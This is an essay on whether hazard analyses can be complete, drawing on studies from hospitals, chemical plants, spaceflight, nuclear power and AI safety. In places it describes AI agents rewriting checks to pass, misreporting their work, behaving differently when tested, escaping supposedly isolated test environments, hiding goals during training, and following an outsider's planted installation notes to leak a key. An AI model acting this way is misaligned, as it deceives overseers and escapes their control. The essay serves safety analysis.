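Nobody can tell from a list of hazards alone whether it omits something important, such as an access key that still works after its owner has left the company. To find out how often this happens, researchers must compare lists with something else, such as another team's list, a record of what went wrong, or an estimate made years later with more knowledge. They have made such comparisons in hospitals, chemical plants, spaceflight and nuclear power, and in each field they found serious gaps or estimates that were far too confident. It is much harder to say how common these failures are.

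### Two teams and one process

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), two teams of hospital staff separately analysed how their hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if staff get the dose wrong. In an FMEA, a team draws a process as a series of steps, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a priority number of up to 1,000.

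The teams drew much the same process and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, which is 17 out of the 100 entries. It is more natural to say that each team found 34% of the other's failures, or that about 20% of the 83 different failures were on both lists.

The teams disagreed even about which failures mattered most, and their five highest-scoring failures did not overlap at all. Team A was most worried about prescribing and monitoring, such as a doctor not checking a patient's kidney function. Team B's top five included giving the drug at the wrong time or the wrong rate. Team B also gave much higher scores. If the hospitals had dealt with every failure that scored 168 or more, they would have dealt with three from team A's list and 34 from team B's.

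Shebl suggests the teams' membership may explain some of this. Team A included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while team B had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. If people mostly list the failures they meet in their own work, a coding agent's developers will tend to list failures of code.

The top-five comparison has a weakness: a team may have listed the other team's main worries but scored them lower. The scores are also a crude guide to importance. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scales only rank failures, so multiplying the scores makes no mathematical sense. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192. One that scores 8, 3 and 8 also gets 192, although it is rarer and much more harmful.

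Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, checked whether one group's most serious risks appeared anywhere on another group's list. They studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA adapted for health care. The other spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through the steps asking questions such as "What if nobody obtained the list of patients?"

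| | SWIFT group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

Each group missed more than half of the risks the other found. The counts of shared risks differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as one.

The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it thought worth analysing further. Five of the 12 only partly matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. The seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new one. The SWIFT group had a third of the FMEA group's six hours, which probably explains some of its omissions, but it also found 33 risks that the FMEA group missed.

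These figures depend on what counts as the same risk. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first, and settled their differences only after adding the category of partial matches. A looser comparison would have found more overlap. The groups were also small, and the FMEA was shorter than guidance often recommends.

Potts and colleagues then compared both lists with the service's earlier safety work, which included incident investigations, interviews and the minutes of its governance board. The investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, although the service takes blood samples.

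The researchers blame the diagram for much of this. It showed only the work that the service controlled, while the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Because both groups used the same diagram, even perfect agreement between them would not have shown that their lists were complete. Statisticians can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither, but a shared gap like this makes that estimate too low.

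Nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. They were experienced and had just spent hours looking for ways their own service could fail, but their confidence was a poor guide to what they had missed.

Few organisations would discover such a gap, because most use only one method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

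### What the lists lacked when something went wrong

If two lists differ, at least one is incomplete, but the missing items may never cause trouble. To check whether they did, Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Thirteen of the 22 relevant incidents were of types the teams had listed. The teams had missed the other nine, of which seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

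The reports went up to January 2009 and the teams met that year, so the hospitals already had evidence of the failure that both teams overlooked. Somebody could have found it by searching the database. This is encouraging, because a better method would have prevented the omission. But an AI developer with a new type of system has fewer past incidents to search.

The size of the gap is debatable. Team B listed giving a drug at the wrong time, which a lenient judge might count as covering a missed dose. Twenty-two incidents is also a small sample, and hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong. The incidents that matched the teams' lists caused minor harm or none, so this is mainly evidence about everyday failures rather than disasters.

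Since the early 1990s, US regulations have required companies to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, on certain processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) used the US Chemical Safety Board's past investigations of serious chemical accidents to examine what had gone wrong with these analyses. He concluded that companies kept misapplying the methods, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated".

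An undetected hazard is missing from the list, while an unappreciated one may be on it with too low a rating. Only an undetected hazard disproves a claim that the list is complete, though either kind can kill people. Other evidence suggests that many accidents involve hazards that engineers already understood. *Don't Miss "Obvious" Hazards*, which covers equipment failures that the CSB investigated, reports that serious accidents continued because companies implemented established guidance poorly. A 2025 article published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes ten common faults in hazard analyses. They include poor hazard identification and ignoring where a relief valve discharges, but about half concern poor records or a failure to follow up.

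Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, claim that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards that arise when operators start a plant, shut it down or maintain it while it is running. They work for a consulting firm in this field, so they may benefit if companies think their existing analyses are inadequate. The percentage also depends on what someone chose to include in the fuller list of hazards used for comparison. But the claim fits the warfarin study, in which the diagram determined what people looked for. An analysis based on normal operation will tend to miss hazards that arise outside it. The coding agent's developers could make the same mistake if they analysed an ordinary working day but not a night when engineers move everything to a new server.

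Accident investigations cannot show how often hazard analyses omit something important, because plants with bad analyses are more likely to have accidents. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 plants have an analysis that omits an important hazard. Over ten years, 10% of those plants have a serious accident, compared with 1% of the other 900. Ten accidents therefore happen at plants with an omission and nine at the rest. An investigator who visited all 19 would find an omission at more than half of them, although only one plant in ten has one. Estimating the true rate would require examining analyses from randomly chosen plants, including those that had no accident.

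### The early Shuttle flights

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. Decades later, NASA's safety staff estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. collectSPACE, a space history website, reported their results beside the estimates people had made at the time. The last column of this table shows what each estimate implies for 25 flights, assuming the flights were independent.

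| Source of estimate | Risk of losing the Shuttle and crew, per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the time | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Engineers at the time | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| NASA in hindsight | 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 | 94% |

The managers' figure was about 11,000 times lower than the hindsight figure for the first flights, and the loss of Challenger makes the managers' figure almost impossible to believe. But the flights provide almost no evidence about whether the engineers or the later analysts were closer to the truth. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20% on the engineers' figure and about 19% on the hindsight figures.

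The case for the higher figure therefore depends on NASA's model. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes how NASA reassessed earlier flights using its current model of the Shuttle's risks, which included lessons from 30 years of flights. Orr (2015), in an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites the same work as giving 1 in 12 for the first flight rather than 1 in 9. Either figure is thousands of times higher than the managers' estimate.

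Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It fell substantially only after events such as the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia exposed those causes. Some changes, such as giving up safety margin for better performance, even increased the risk. As with the Nimrod's thirty years of service, people had learned much less about the danger from 24 successful flights than they might have hoped.

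The gap between the old and new estimates reflects more than omitted hazards. Challenger broke up because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the original designers did not foresee that hot gas would erode these seals, so the hazard was omitted at that stage. By 1986, NASA had long known about the erosion but did not take it seriously enough, and managers launched in record low temperatures.

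Hamlin also warns that it is easy to point out risks 30 years later, when they are obvious. An engineer in 1981 might have listed O-ring erosion among hundreds of other possible faults, with no reason to single it out. Someone who knows how Challenger was lost will find it hard to imagine reading that list and overlooking the O-rings.

### What a review of reactor safety said about completeness

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. It was the first attempt to calculate the overall risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of failures. The analysts used fault trees and event trees, which start from one failure and branch according to which safety systems then work. From an enormous number of possible accident sequences, they picked the relatively few they thought mattered for core melt,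 in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts.

The NRC then asked an independent group to review the study. The group's report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), concluded that nobody can make such trees complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts instead need to show, with reasonable assurance, that everything they have left out adds up to only a small part of the risk. The group called an omission significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

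This standard is much more useful than "we have thought of everything". A missing sequence that triples the risk might change the decision, but one that adds 1% would not. The study had estimated that the known sequences it left out added little risk in total. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, though they had not checked it independently. But the estimate could not include sequences that nobody had thought of.

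The group looked at experience for signs of accidents the study had not listed. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the group thought this might be long enough for early signs of unlisted major accidents to begin to appear. It recognised none, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

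The members disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some concluded that unidentified sequences would at most multiply the study's estimate by a small factor, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was up to a hundred times higher than the study's estimate, so experience could not rule out a much higher chance than the study had estimated.

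Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk. It had probably made too little allowance for failures with a shared cause, which would make its estimate too low. But it had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, which would make the estimate too high. The group was sure only that the study was overconfident. The study said its results could be wrong by a factor of five, and the group thought this range too narrow. The group also did not accept the study's conclusion, reached after considering these hazards, that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the total risk.

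In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, which the group had found misleading, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

The group also complained that the NRC gave too little weight in its research and regulation to human error and small leaks of cooling water, which the study had identified as important sources of risk. In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The analysts had already identified these kinds of failure, so a more complete list would not have helped much.

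### Comparing lists of AI risks

AI researchers have no record of accidents comparable to the CSB's or NASA's, but they have many published lists of risks. The AI Risk Repository, an MIT database, sorts the risks from such lists into common categories, so readers can see which categories a list omits. These omissions are harder to interpret than those in the warfarin study, where both groups had the same job. A paper on biased hiring software does not need to cover biological weapons, so leaving them out is not an oversight.

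A fairer test would give two teams the same AI system, intended use and definition of serious harm. For the coding agent, the company could ask its developers and its security staff each to list the hazards independently. It should avoid giving both teams the same diagram of the agent's work, or at least ask a third person what the diagram leaves out. If the security staff's three most serious hazards were missing from the developers' list, the company would know it had more work to do.

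In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had reached real outside systems. The developers had wrongly assumed that the test environments were isolated. Calculating a failure rate from these incidents would require a count of the tests in which isolation held. The incidents are also poor examples of an unforeseen hazard, because the debate-based safety case had already listed an agent's escape as a route to harm in 2025.

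Developers can reasonably leave harm to outsiders off a test's list of hazards if the agent really cannot reach anything outside the test environment. When that assumption is false, all of the omitted hazards become possible together. Similarly, an early decision about what to include in the warfarin service's diagram removed a whole group of hazards from the discussion. The coding agent's developers could therefore write down every assumption they used to shorten their list, and test those before searching for more exotic failures. To test isolation, an engineer could start by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

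## Can a list of hazards be made complete by the way it is built?

The hospital teams listed the failures they could think of, so their lists depended on who was in the room and on the diagram in front of them. An analyst can instead build a list by a procedure that is supposed to leave no gaps, or use an argument that covers every route to harm without listing any. Both approaches can deal with dangers that a discussion would miss, but they still rely on a claim that something else is complete, such as a diagram, a model or a set of assumptions.

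### Dividing all harms by yes-or-no questions

Every possible harm either involves a stolen key or does not, so these two categories cover everything. They still do if the analyst splits each one with another yes-or-no question. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use this logic to classify the harms AI could cause to a whole society. They ask five questions in order, and a "yes" leads to the next one.

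| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

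A "yes" to the last question gives type 6, state weaponization.

The division can reveal hazards that an earlier list missed. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier taxonomy assumed that an AI system's creators share one intention, so it left out harm from many systems with different makers. Their type 1 covers such cases, and they describe it as a hedge in case types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. In their fictional example, automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need people and use up the resources that people depend on.

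But it is easy to make categories that cover every harm. Critch and Russell note that an analyst could divide harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would be exhaustive but give no insight. Even sensible categories can cover every harm without anyone knowing which harms belong in them. Suppose thousands of banks and power companies use the coding agent, and the outsider's installation notes reach all of them on the same day. A single company made the agent and expected it to have a major impact but pose no substantial risk, so this disaster is type 3, "worse than expected". It does not count as criminal weaponization, even though the outsider is a criminal, because the taxonomy's questions are about the people who created the AI. A developer who looked at type 3 beforehand would have learned nothing about installation notes. Nor could the developer have filled the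 category by asking its staff what they expected, because type 3 consists of harms from systems whose creators expected no substantial risk.

Although every harm logically belongs in some category, people have to classify harms from descriptions, which may be too vague to sort. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper on the MIT database of published risks, tried to classify 1,725 risks by what caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and when they happened, and succeeded for 1,480 (86%). Another 136 descriptions did not contain enough information, and 87 were discarded because they did not describe a risk, such as one that consisted only of "Governance - Regulation".

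Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in the Reactor Safety Study, and guide it with a five-level taxonomy. At the top are an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of the world it could affect. The upper three levels are meant to give broad coverage. The lowest level lists individual hazards only as examples, and assessors have to add their own.

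Two of their techniques help assessors do this. In bottleneck analysis, assessors take one feature of the system, such as its knowledge of cybersecurity, and ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. In the second technique, they ask separately what harm the system could do by performing badly and by performing well. An agent that deletes the wrong database has performed badly, but the one that followed the installation notes performed well, and a team that looked only for errors would probably miss that kind of harm.

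There is still little evidence for this framework. Experts who reviewed it liked its treatment of competence and incompetence, and suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first. But their approval does not show how many hazards assessors would find with it, and the workbook that implements it was still in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given, and that the framework cannot fully address risks nobody is aware of.

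### Starting from the plan

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made the list of scenarios part of the definition of risk. On their account, somebody who asks about a risk wants to know what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the set of all the triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

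Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequences. They extended the definition to require a complete set of scenarios, so an analyst who leaves one out has described only part of the risk. The easiest way to complete the set is to add "anything else" as a final scenario, but the analyst then has to estimate the likelihood and consequences of something unknown.

Analysts of AI risk usually have to choose a small number of scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that many current methods may therefore give only a lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can still help a company compare safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough. Jackson and colleagues also say there is no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only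 partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks.

One way to generate scenarios is to write down how things should go and then look for departures. Chemical engineers do this in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant into parts, states what each part should do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to it: "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than", with "early" and "late" where timing matters. For a pipe that should carry coolant to a reactor, the team might consider a blockage under "no" and coolant flowing backwards under "reverse". For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent the harm.

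The coding agent's safety story is also a plan with steps, so the company can treat it in the same way. Applying four guide words to the four steps gives sixteen possible failures:

| Step | No | Less | Other than | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards finished work and truthful reports | Training gives no reward for truth when graders cannot check the report | Graders reward an honest "I failed" less than a confident claim of success | Graders reward reports that sound thorough | Developers start rewarding truthful reports after the model has learned to exaggerate |
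| 2. The model learns to do the work and report truthfully | It never learns to report failure, because it rarely failed in training | It reports the main change but omits smaller ones | It learns to pass automatic checks by rewriting them | It reports a mistake only at the end of the task, hours after making it |
| 3. Tests would reveal it if the model had learned something else | Nobody tests the agent on the company's oldest programs | Tests last ten minutes, while real tasks last a day | Tests show how the model behaves when it can tell that it is in a test | The results arrive after release |
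| 4. In use it behaves as it did in the tests | It stops halfway and leaves a database half-converted | It checks its work less carefully on long tasks | The supplier replaces the model with a version that nobody has tested | It deletes a database as instructed, but only after a colleague has started using it again |

Someone could fill in this table in an afternoon, and several of the failures in it are easy to fix. For example, the company could refuse a supplier's update until it has repeated the tests. The guide words also make people look at every step, including those they might otherwise skip because everybody assumes they work.

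The words do not guarantee a complete list of hazards, however. The set of words is exhaustive mainly because "other than" covers every departure that the more specific words leave out, but "other than" gives the team very little guidance. At step 2, it covers everything the model could learn except the right thing, and the table names one example.

The table also omits the story about the installation notes, because all four steps hold in that story and there is no departure to find. If the company added a fifth step, "The agent takes instructions only from our engineers", the phrase "other than our engineers" would suggest the outsider almost at once. But somebody would first have to realise that the plan needed this step. A HAZOP can be only as complete as its description of the plan, just as the warfarin teams could not get far beyond their diagram.

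### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed to find harm that occurs when every part works as intended. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, is a co-author of its handbook. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Decide which losses matter, and which states of the system could lead to them in the worst conditions.
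2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what information they get back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or stop a safe one from having its effect.

At stage 3, the analyst considers four possibilities for a command: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. One command in the coding agent's system is "cancel the access keys". The engineers might never give it. They might cancel keys that a payment system is using, cancel stolen keys too late, or cancel stolen keys for only an hour, after which the system restores them automatically.

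In the installation notes example, part of the failure is that the key is cancelled too late, because nobody reads the agent's report until the morning. An analyst could find this problem without imagining the outsider, the library or the notes. An alarm whenever a key leaves the company would help with several different routes by which a key could leak.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The case was about control, meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the agent is trying to cause it. He listed 18 hazards and followed one, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He found multiple ways each command could be unsafe and worked out possible causes for four examples. The causes included commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, a safeguard that fails unnoticed because nobody checks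 that it worked, and too much trust in a human reviewer's judgement.

The pressure to delay a shutdown is a good example of what this method adds. The shutdown procedure could be flawless, but the security staff might not have the authority to use it if the research managers object, and a test of the AI model would not reveal this.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, but he does not claim that only STPA could find them. His demonstration was not a fair comparison, because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and he did not ask a second team to spend the same time on it without STPA. He also reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

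The four possibilities at stage 3 come close to covering everything that can be wrong with a single command, so whether the list of hazards is complete depends mostly on the earlier stages. If the analyst leaves a person, a command or a loss out of the diagram, nobody will consider it at stage 3. All six losses Mylius listed for his demonstration were losses to the AI company, such as stolen intellectual property or a damaged reputation. He says a full analysis might include other people's losses. Without them, a team could complete every later stage correctly and never consider harm the agent does to members of the public.

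### Have AI developers neglected hazard analysis?

Mylius found in 2025 that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no structured method for finding hazards. Feakins and colleagues argued in 2026 that safety cases for AI start too late, and the same criticism applies here. They say that in other industries a safety case reports the results of a process that begins with identifying hazards, whereas frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams but rarely consider enough of that process.

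Without that process, a safety case can turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a related danger, that someone who has to argue that a system is safe may define its use narrowly enough to leave inconvenient risks out of the argument.

The criticism is partly about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers evaluate models rigorously and that developers already publish much of the material for a hazard log, which is engineers' record of each hazard and what they have done about it. But they base their case on a comparison of published methods, which does not show how many more hazards an AI company would find if it worked like an aircraft manufacturer. Mylius's demonstration comes closer to showing this, but it is only one example.

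Established methods do not guarantee a complete list of hazards either. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case whose main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. They support this claim by examining two hazardous events: the system hides its real goals during training, or it helps someone make, for example, biological or nuclear weapons. They present these events only as examples, and a real safety case would still need a claim that its list of hazards is complete.

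### Blocking something that every route needs

Suppose the coding agent's developers give up on listing routes. They argue instead that nobody can use the agent to steal customers' records unless it holds a key that opens them, and then they make sure it never holds one. This is a necessary-condition argument. If H(r) means that route r leads to harm and C is the necessary condition, it has the form:

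1. For every r, if H(r), then C.
2. Not C.
3. Therefore, for every r, not H(r).

The argument is valid, and it covers routes that nobody has imagined. Malicious installation notes, planted bug reports and a trick invented next year all fail if the agent has no key to give away. The argument also limits the total risk, no matter how the routes are related. If the agent has a 1% chance of obtaining a key, the total risk from all the routes that need one is at most 1%, however many there are.

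Step 1 is now the completeness claim. Suppose the agent writes a reporting tool, and an engineer runs it with her own keys. The tool has a flaw that makes the records visible to anyone on the internet. The agent never held a key, but the records are gone. To allow for such routes, the developers need a second term:

P(harm) ≤ P(C) + P(harm without C)

If the second term is 2%, the limit rises from 1% to 3%. Even if the developers made it impossible for the agent to obtain a key, the limit would still be 2%.

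The condition can be an ability instead of an object. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that if tests show that an AI system lacks an ability, assessors can give a very low probability to every route that requires it. Google DeepMind has used an argument of this general kind. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that tests can establish only a minimum level of ability, because testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do. A claim that the agent has no key is easier to defend than a claim that it lacks an ability, because an engineer can look up which keys the agent holds, but there is no register of its abilities.

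### Proof inside a model of the world

The developers could try to replace this informal argument with a mathematical proof. They would build a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, state exactly what must never happen, and prove that it cannot happen in the model.

In one simple model, the agent can produce any message, every message goes through a gateway, and the gateway forwards a message only if its destination is on an approved list. The developers want to prove that no message ever reaches an unapproved address. At the start, no message has reached one. If none of the first n messages has, then the next message either goes to an approved address or is discarded by the gateway, so none of the first n + 1 has either. By induction, no message ever will.

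This proof covers infinitely many sequences of messages without listing any. It also does not depend on what the agent wants or how clever it is, because the agent in the model can produce anything. Wisakanto and colleagues say the most dependable assurances about advanced AI will be the ones people can prove.

The result applies to the real system only if the model allows everything the real system can do. If the model leaves something out, the proof can succeed for a dangerous system. Allowing too much is safer, because the worst outcome is that the proof fails for a system that is actually safe. Suppose engineers move the agent to a new server with its own internet connection. Messages can now leave without passing through the gateway, even though the proof still contains no mistake. Similarly, a proof that assumed isolation would not have protected the AI developers who wrongly assumed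 in 2026 that their tests were isolated.

It is also much easier to prove something about a gateway than about the AI model behind it. The company may need a proof about the model, because an agent that can reach approved addresses can still do harm there, for instance by deleting a customer's data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for large general-purpose neural networks, since people have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software.

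### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use a neural network's internal structure to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without having to observe a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one ARC researcher, describes the plan. Researchers would watch a network during training and identify the structure it acquires. They would use this structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that calculates the network's average behaviour, and combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the network will receive. This would give an estimated probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the network until that estimate was acceptably low.

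The estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC illustrates this by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. The number 6 (2 × 3) does, while 8 (2 × 2 × 2) does not. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 540 of them have an even number of prime factors. An ordinary survey would estimate 54% for the whole billion. The estimator instead starts by assuming that the share is half and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so its estimate is about 50.000004%.

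The second way of reasoning is appealing for assessing a dishonest AI system, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would do well in a survey of its test behaviour, however it behaved elsewhere. But the estimate assumes that even and odd cases are about equally common, which mathematicians have proved, and that the answer for one number gives no information about the answer for another, which nobody has proved. ARC accepts that an estimator like this could perform terribly if its assumptions are false.

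It expects every such failure to have a structural explanation, which somebody could add to the estimator as advice. Even if this is true, the explanation might come too late to help. The developers need to know about a dangerous structure before they rely on the estimate, so they have to claim they have found all the structure that matters. This is still a completeness claim, although it is about the inside of a network instead of events in the world.

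Searching the finished network may not be enough to show that a list of hazards is complete. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. A scrambled network could hide a dangerous structure in the same way, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training.

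The plan is at an early stage. ARC has an algorithm for a simple type of network that estimates average output more efficiently than sampling. But its accuracy is an average over networks with random settings, and trained networks have settings that are far from random. The researcher says the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work.

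Describing the coding agent's inputs is also difficult. ARC is willing to learn from samples what people will ask an AI system. It reasons that training may have shaped the system to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This is reasonable for requests for homework help, but the outsider wrote the installation notes to fool the agent and could choose wording that appears in none of the samples.

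## Does a failed search for further hazards show that few remain?

Suppose the coding agent's developers have finished their list of hazards, and a security team spends two weeks looking for an important one they missed but finds nothing. How much this should reassure the developers depends on how likely it was before the search that they had missed one, and how likely the team was to find it if there was one.

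Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these two figures. Let M mean that an important hazard is missing from the list, and E that the search comes back empty. Suppose the developers thought M was 50% likely, and the team would find such a hazard 70% of the time. The team would then miss it 30% of the time, while a search for something that does not exist is certain to come back empty:

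P(M | E) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23%

A search that finds nothing cannot raise the probability that a hazard was missed, but it may barely lower it. If the team had only a 20% chance of finding a missed hazard, the probability would fall from 50% to 44%. If the developers had started with a probability of 90%, even a search with a 70% chance of finding the hazard would lower it only to 73%.

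A search's power is the chance that it finds a missing hazard, and companies rarely know it. A power of 70% would be generous for teams like the two warfarin groups, which each missed more than half of the risks the other found. If a second search with 70% power also found nothing, the probability that a hazard is still missing would fall from 23% to about 8%, but only if the second team were not prone to overlook the same things as the first. If it used the same diagram and made the same assumptions, the probability might stay close to 23%.

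### The no alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference about theories. Physicists cannot yet test string theory by experiment, but some trust it partly because a long search has produced no good rival. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) sets out to prove that failing to find a rival can be evidence for a theory.

Their reasoning has two steps. If a theory had many possible rivals, scientists who looked hard would probably have found one, so their failure suggests that there are few. And the fewer rivals there are, the more likely it is that scientists have already found the right theory. Here a "right" theory is one that agrees with all past and future observations. The proof needs five assumptions:

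1. For anyone who already knows how many rivals exist, the failed search is no further evidence about whether the theory is right.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. More rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is right.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of rivals for which the smaller number makes both a failed search and a right theory more likely.

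If these conditions hold, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is right, even for someone who suspects, but isn't certain, that it has infinitely many rivals.

The second assumption is doubtful for hazards. An agent with many tools probably has more ways to fail than a simple one and is harder to search for hazards. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that does not need this assumption. Still, the theorem shows only that the probability rises, and a company deciding whether to release a system needs to know by how much.

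Dawid and colleagues point out that a search may also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The failure is evidence for this explanation too, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory.

A failed search for hazards can also be evidence that the team is bad at finding them. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that a hazard is missing, and that their team is equally likely to be good or bad at finding hazards of this kind. A good team would find a missing hazard in 90% of searches, and a bad one in 10%. One empty search lowers the chance of a missing hazard to 33%, but raises the chance that the team is bad from 50% to 63%. Ten empty searches by this team would still leave a 15% chance of a missing hazard. If each search instead had an independent 50% chance of finding a missing hazard, ten empty searches would leave only a 0.1%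 chance.

Dawid and colleagues suggest judging how much evidence a failed search provides by looking at the record of similar theories. If theories of the same type have often predicted experiments correctly, they probably had few rivals, and the new theory may have few as well. A company could similarly check how often an empty search was followed by an incident that the searchers should have predicted.

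Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that something other than observation can support a theory. The objection is less of a problem for hazards, because those that a search missed sometimes cause observable accidents.

### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a more damaging objection, arguing that scientists have a poor record of thinking of alternatives to their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, one of his examples is the succession from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', Newton's and today's. The evidence available when each theory was dominant also strongly supported the later ones, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford concludes that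 today's scientists are probably overlooking good alternatives too.

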